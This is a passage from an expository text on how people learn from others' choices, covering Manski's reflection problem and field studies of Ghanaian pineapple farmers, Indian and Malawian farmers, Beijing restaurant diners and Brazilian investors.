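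A better test would tell people something that changes how informative others' choices are before they have experienced the effect. Suppose a farmer has found over many years that the most common seed in her valley is usually the right one. This spring she hears that all her neighbours sowed the same seed because the merchant had run out of the other. If she calculates, she stops treating their choice as evidence at once. If she relies on a learned weight, she copies them anyway, and the weight falls only as copying fails. With a learning rate of 0.1 and unfamiliar seeds each time, halving the weight would take about seven failures, which could happen within a minute or two in an online experiment but would take seven years for a farmer with one harvest a year.

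## Evidence from farms, restaurants and investments

Farmers, diners and investors make real decisions, but it is much harder to show that they copied anyone than it is in the laboratory, where an experimenter decides whose choices and results each participant sees. Outside the laboratory, people choose their own neighbours, friends and advisers, and researchers often can't tell who was watching whom.

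### Why similar neighbours prove little

Suppose the farmers in one village all use a lot of fertiliser and those in the next village all use little. Farmers in each village may be copying each other, but they may also share a type of soil, a shop that sells fertiliser cheaply or a taste for new methods. Even if they do influence each other, the village average is both a cause and a result of what each farmer does, because she is part of the village. Manski (1993), in *Identification of Endogenous Social Effects*, called this the reflection problem. In a later lecture, *Identification Problems in the Social Sciences and Life* (2006), he compares it to watching a person and his mirror image move together. However long he watched, someone who knew nothing about optics could not tell whether the person moves the image, the image moves the person or something else moves both.

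A simple version of Manski's model shows the difficulty:

fertiliser use = β × village average + γ × soil quality

Here β measures how strongly a farmer responds to the rest of the village, and γ how strongly she responds to her own soil. If everyone in a village has the same soil, the village average is γ × soil quality / (1 − β). Suppose farmers use 10 bags each in a village with soil quality 5, and 20 bags each in a village with soil quality 10. These figures are consistent both with farmers who ignore each other (β = 0, γ = 2) and with farmers who copy each other a great deal (β = 0.5, γ = 1). Data from more villages with uniform soil would not distinguish the two cases. The difference matters for policy because a subsidy that directly led every farmer to use one more bag would raise average use by one bag in the first case but by two in the second, where farmers would also respond to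 each other.

Researchers can sometimes separate the two cases if soil quality varies both within and between villages. Farmers in the same village face the same average, so comparing them gives γ, while comparing villages gives γ / (1 − β). If one extra point of soil quality goes with one more bag of fertiliser within villages and two more between them, β is 0.5. But this calculation fails if villages with better soil also have better roads, or anything else that raises fertiliser use.

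It also depends on knowing whom farmers watch. Manski (1991) gives the example of a researcher who knows only students' ability, ethnicity and achievement. If she assumes that students compare themselves with others of the same ability and ethnicity, the data will be consistent with students simply matching their group's achievement. The same data will be consistent with the group having no influence at all if she assumes that students compare themselves with everyone of their ethnicity.

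These problems have affected well-known studies. In 1957, James Coleman and colleagues traced how a new antibiotic spread among doctors who knew each other. *Learning About a New Technology* (Conley and Udry, 2008) cites a later analysis arguing that the apparent contagion disappears after accounting for how heavily the drug was marketed.

A convincing study needs independent evidence of who learns from whom. It also needs an event that changes what a person's contacts did or earned without changing her own circumstances. Random assignment is the surest way to create one. Even then, the researcher has to separate learning from other causes of similar behaviour, such as the wish to protect one's reputation, which Bikhchandani and colleagues include in their list.

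### Pineapple growers in Ghana

Conley and Udry's 2010 study used unexpectedly good and bad harvests as such events. In three villages in southern Ghana, farmers who had long grown maize and cassava were turning to pineapple for export to Europe. The share of farmers growing it rose from less than 10% in 1990 to more than 46% in 1997. Growers disagreed about how much fertiliser pineapple needed, and the agriculture ministry recommended more than ten times what they used on average.

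Interviewers visited 180 households about every six weeks for two years and mapped their plots with GPS. They also asked each farmer about seven others, picked at random from the sample in the same village: "Have you ever gone to ___ for advice about your farm?" If either farmer in a pair said yes, Conley and Udry counted the two as contacts. The median farmer had two contacts. Some contacts farmed far from each other, which was essential to the study because it meant that a farmer's advisers were not always the people who shared his weather and pests.

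Growers planted pineapple throughout the year, so a contact's harvest often came in between two of a farmer's own plantings. The researchers counted a harvest as good news if its profit exceeded the median on nearby plots, usually within a kilometre, where growers had made a similar fertiliser choice at about the same time. When a farmer saw one good harvest, they calculated an index:

index = (contact's fertiliser per plant − farmer's own last amount) / farmer's experience

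The index is zero when there is no good news. It is positive if the successful contact used more fertiliser than the farmer had, and negative if the contact used less. Conley and Udry then tested whether the index predicted the change in the farmer's own use, after allowing for what other growers nearby were using. This matters because growers who face the same change in moisture or weeds are likely to adjust their fertiliser in the same direction.

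The index predicted the change in fertiliser use. A typical increase in the index (one standard deviation) went with about 4 cedis more fertiliser per plant, when average use was 2 cedis. A farmer also became more likely to switch between using some fertiliser and using none when contacts who had made the same choice as him earned less than expected. A typical increase in such bad news raised the chance of switching from 13% to about 72%. These estimates come from only 107 decisions by 47 farmers, so their direction is more reliable than their size.

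The strongest check uses maize and cassava. Everyone in these villages already understood these crops, so farmers should have learned little from a neighbour's good harvest. Because farmers use no fertiliser on maize and cassava, the researchers looked at labour instead.

| Crop and whose good news | Change in labour for a typical increase in the index |
|---|---|
| Pineapple, contacts | +37% of median use |
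| Maize and cassava, contacts | +7% of average use, not significant |
| Maize and cassava, farmers nearby | +33% of average use |

The last row illustrates the reflection problem. Neighbours changed their labour together because their fields faced the same conditions. If Conley and Udry had treated the farmers next door as the reference group, as many earlier studies did, they would have mistaken this for strong learning about a crop that nobody needed to learn about.

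Farmers choose whom to ask for advice, which could also bias the findings. If wealthy farmers used more fertiliser and talked to each other, a wealthy farmer would often see good results from high use and then use more himself. But that would not explain why other farmers cut back after their contacts did well with less. The result held when the researchers replaced actual contacts with contacts predicted from ties such as clan and age. They could not rule out that early adopters of pineapple respond to others more than most farmers do.

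### Inference or copying success

The results count against a fixed rule of copying whoever did best. Only novices clearly responded to good news about pineapple, and they responded to veterans' harvests rather than to other novices'. A farmer who followed the rule would keep copying however long he had grown the crop, and would copy a good maize harvest as readily as a good pineapple harvest. A Bayesian would behave much as these farmers did, because one more harvest changes his beliefs less when he already has a lot of evidence.

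Farmers' response to bad news is also hard to explain by copying alone. A farmer who uses no fertiliser becomes more likely to try some after hearing that a contact who also used none did badly, even though the contact's result doesn't show him a better amount to copy. He would respond this way if he kept a running estimate of what each amount of fertiliser earns, because the bad result would lower his estimate for using none.

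He could form such estimates without Bayes' rule. Conley and Udry note that their assumptions fit standard models of reinforcement learning, in which the farmer would update a score for each option using his own and his contacts' payoffs, and adjust each score less as he gained experience. They also assume that a farmer learns from a harvest only about the amount of fertiliser used to grow it, because farmers described their own learning this way. A Bayesian who expected yields to change smoothly with fertiliser would infer something about yields at 3 cedis of fertiliser per plant from harvests at 2 and 4. Keeping a separate score for each option looks more like following a simple rule, although a Bayesian who expected no such smooth relationship would do the same.

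About a quarter of the farmers increased their fertiliser after seeing others do well with a lot of it, and their profits rose by 122 cedis per plant on average. About as many cut back after seeing others do well with little, and their profits rose by only 62 cedis. Conley and Udry believe that cutting back was usually a mistake, partly because almost all the growers were using fertiliser when the researchers returned years later. A Bayesian with little experience would also sometimes copy someone whose good harvest was luck, so such mistakes don't show that the farmers reasoned badly.

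Only 19 growers had planted often enough to compare how they responded to their own harvests and to other people's. The two responses did not differ significantly, though with so few growers a sizeable difference could have gone undetected. In the Chennai experiments, by contrast, people gave a partner's draws much less weight than their own.

Farmers do not learn this much from each other everywhere. Conley and Udry describe an experiment in western Kenya by Esther Duflo, Michael Kremer and Jonathan Robinson, who gave randomly chosen farmers information about the profitability of fertiliser and recorded whom they knew. Information from neighbours and from farmers' own experience both played very little part in later decisions about fertiliser. So the farmers were not simply ignoring other people, and something other than a lack of information probably held them back.

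### When one neighbour's success is not enough

A farmer learns less from a neighbour's harvest when their land is different. In 1995, Andrew Foster and Mark Rosenzweig used a national survey of rural Indian households to study the Green Revolution's high-yielding seeds. Farmers earned more from the new seeds as they and their neighbours gained experience with them. But farmers did not fully take into account how much their own trials would teach the village, a problem Banerjee also found among his diners. Foster and Rosenzweig did not know who talked to whom, so they had to treat each village as one reference group.

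In a 2004 study, Kaivan Munshi compared Indian wheat and rice growers. Growing conditions varied more in the rice regions, and the early high-yielding rice was more sensitive to them. Wheat growers responded strongly to their neighbours' experience, while rice growers responded less and experimented more on their own land.

Bayesian inference would predict this. Suppose a farmer has one harvest of her own and one from a neighbour, and luck gives each a variance of 9. If their land is identical, she should weight the two harvests equally. If their land differs, and this adds a variance of 18 when she uses his harvest to judge her own field, she should give his harvest a weight of 9 / (9 + 9 + 18), or a quarter. A farmer who copied whoever had the best harvest would not adjust for differences in land. But rice growers could have learned from disappointing results to trust their neighbours less,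 without thinking about soil. Wheat and rice regions also differ in other ways, so the comparison is weaker evidence than an experiment.

In a study published in 2021, Lori Beaman and colleagues ran an experiment in 200 villages in Malawi to test whether farmers need to see more than one adopter before they adopt a new technique themselves. The technique was pit planting, in which farmers sow in hollows that hold rainwater. Two farmers in each village received training, and the researchers randomly varied how these two were chosen. In some villages, they chose them using maps of who knew whom.

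The best pair of farmers to train depends on how many adopters other farmers need to know before they are persuaded. Suppose each trained farmer has ten contacts. If the two have no contacts in common, 20 people know one trained farmer and nobody knows both. If they share six, 14 people know at least one trained farmer, and six of those know both. When one adopter is enough to persuade someone, the pair with no shared contacts could persuade more people, 20 rather than 14. When it takes two, only the pair with shared contacts could persuade anyone, and they could persuade six people.

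Beaman and colleagues found that the technique spread further when they used the maps to choose whom to train. They also found that many farmers seemed to need more than one source before adopting it, so a useful technique may not spread at all if the trained farmers are too scattered.

A farmer who calculates can need to see two adopters before she adopts, just like one who follows a rule of thumb. The cautious farmer in the first section would sow the new seed only if she was more than two-thirds sure of it. If she starts at even odds and each adopter's evidence is right 60% of the time, one adopter makes her 60% sure and a second, independent one makes her 69% sure, so she waits for the second. To distinguish her from someone who just counts adopters, researchers would have to vary how reliable each adopter's evidence was, or whether one had copied the other.

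### A restaurant's most popular dishes

Diners rarely know the people who ate at a restaurant last week and have little reason to please them. In *Observational Learning*, Cai, Chen and Fang (2007) took advantage of this at a Beijing restaurant chain with about 60 hot dishes on its menu. At five branches, randomly chosen tables had a sign listing the previous week's five best-selling dishes, and the other tables had no sign.

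A sign might increase a dish's sales just by drawing attention to it, so the researchers placed signs at four other branches that listed five "sample dishes". These included the branch's three best sellers but didn't identify them as popular. The researchers analysed 12,895 bills from the week before the signs appeared and the eight days with signs. The table shows how much each sign changed the chance that a bill included a listed dish, in percentage points.

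| Sign | Compared with tables without signs | Also allowing for the week before |
|---|---|---|
| Five most popular dishes | +2.1 | +3.2 |
| Five sample dishes | +0.8 | +0.2 |

Without a sign, about 16% of tables ordered any given top-five dish. With the sign, diners ordered two or three more of each dish per hundred tables. Cai and colleagues put the relative increase at 13–18%, and at 13–20% in the published version (2009). The effect of the sample dishes was not statistically significant, though its margin of error includes increases of almost two percentage points. Drawing attention to a dish may therefore increase orders a little, but the researchers report that popularity had a significant effect beyond that of attention.

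Diners at tables with the popularity sign were also eight or nine percentage points more likely to call themselves "very satisfied". The sample dishes had no clear effect on satisfaction. The sign may have led people to better food or just made a long menu easier to use, and the survey can't separate these explanations.

A dish's popularity should matter more to someone who doesn't know the menu. Cai and colleagues found a stronger effect among people who had visited fewer than six times, but the difference was small and depended on where they drew the line between frequent and infrequent visitors. A Bayesian and someone who copies when uncertain would both respond more to popularity when the menu is unfamiliar, so the experiment provides better evidence that people use others' decisions than of how they use them.

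The restaurants later adopted the signs as a regular practice. During the experiment, the rankings came from diners who had never seen a sign, but later rankings would partly reflect the effect of earlier signs. A diner who treated each week's ranking as independent evidence about the food would be making a naive inference.

### Buying what a friend buys

A person who buys the same investment as a friend may believe that the friend knows something, or she may want what the friend has. Bursztyn, Ederer and colleagues (2014), in *Understanding Mechanisms Underlying Peer Effects*, worked with a Brazilian brokerage to separate these motives. The firm offered a new one-year investment to 150 pairs of clients who were friends or relatives. The minimum stake was 2,000 reais, about half the median client's monthly income. Clients could not resell the investment or get it anywhere else.

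Brokers telephoned one friend in each pair first. If that person wanted to invest, a lottery decided whether the purchase went through, so some people chose the investment but could not own it. The broker called the second friend the same day. Chance determined whether the broker mentioned the first friend's choice and the result of the lottery. The table covers the 78 pairs in which the first friend had wanted to invest.

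| What the second person heard about the friend | Wanted to invest |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 11 of 26 (42%) |
| Friend chose it but lost the lottery | 17 of 24 (71%) |
| Friend chose it and now owned it | 26 of 28 (93%) |

Hearing about the friend's decision alone raised the investment rate by 29 percentage points, and the friend's ownership raised it by another 22. Both differences are only just statistically significant, and the groups are so small that two different decisions in the middle group would have changed its rate by eight points. The pairs were also close friends or family, and studies of co-workers have found smaller effects.

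Several months later, the brokerage surveyed the clients about the reasons for their decisions. Of those who had heard about their friend's choice, 67% said it had improved their opinion of the investment, and these people had been more likely to invest. This supports the idea that clients learned from their friends' choices, although they had to remember their earlier opinions, and the brokerage asked them directly about the motives the researchers were studying.

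Among clients who rated their own financial knowledge as low, hearing that a friend had chosen the investment but lost the lottery raised the share who wanted it by 58 percentage points. There was no increase among clients who rated their knowledge higher. The effect also seemed larger when the friend was knowledgeable (38 points against 13), but this difference could easily be due to chance. Bayesian inference and copying when uncertain would both produce a stronger effect among clients who knew less, whereas a simple urge to do what a friend does would not obviously be limited to them.

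The extra effect of ownership requires another explanation, since the friend had made the same decision in both cases. Among people who invested after hearing that their friend owned the investment, 60% said that wanting to earn the same return was a significant factor, and 44% said the same of being able to discuss the investment with their friend. Learning may still explain some of the effect, since more people said that their opinion had improved when the friend owned the investment (74%) than when the friend had lost the lottery (57%), though this difference was not statistically significant.

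Expected utility theory allows for a wish to keep up with a friend, but researchers can easily mistake that wish for learning. In ordinary markets, people who choose an investment usually get it, so a researcher would see only the combined effect of learning and the wish to keep up, about 50 points, and might conclude that people trusted their friends' judgement far more than they did.
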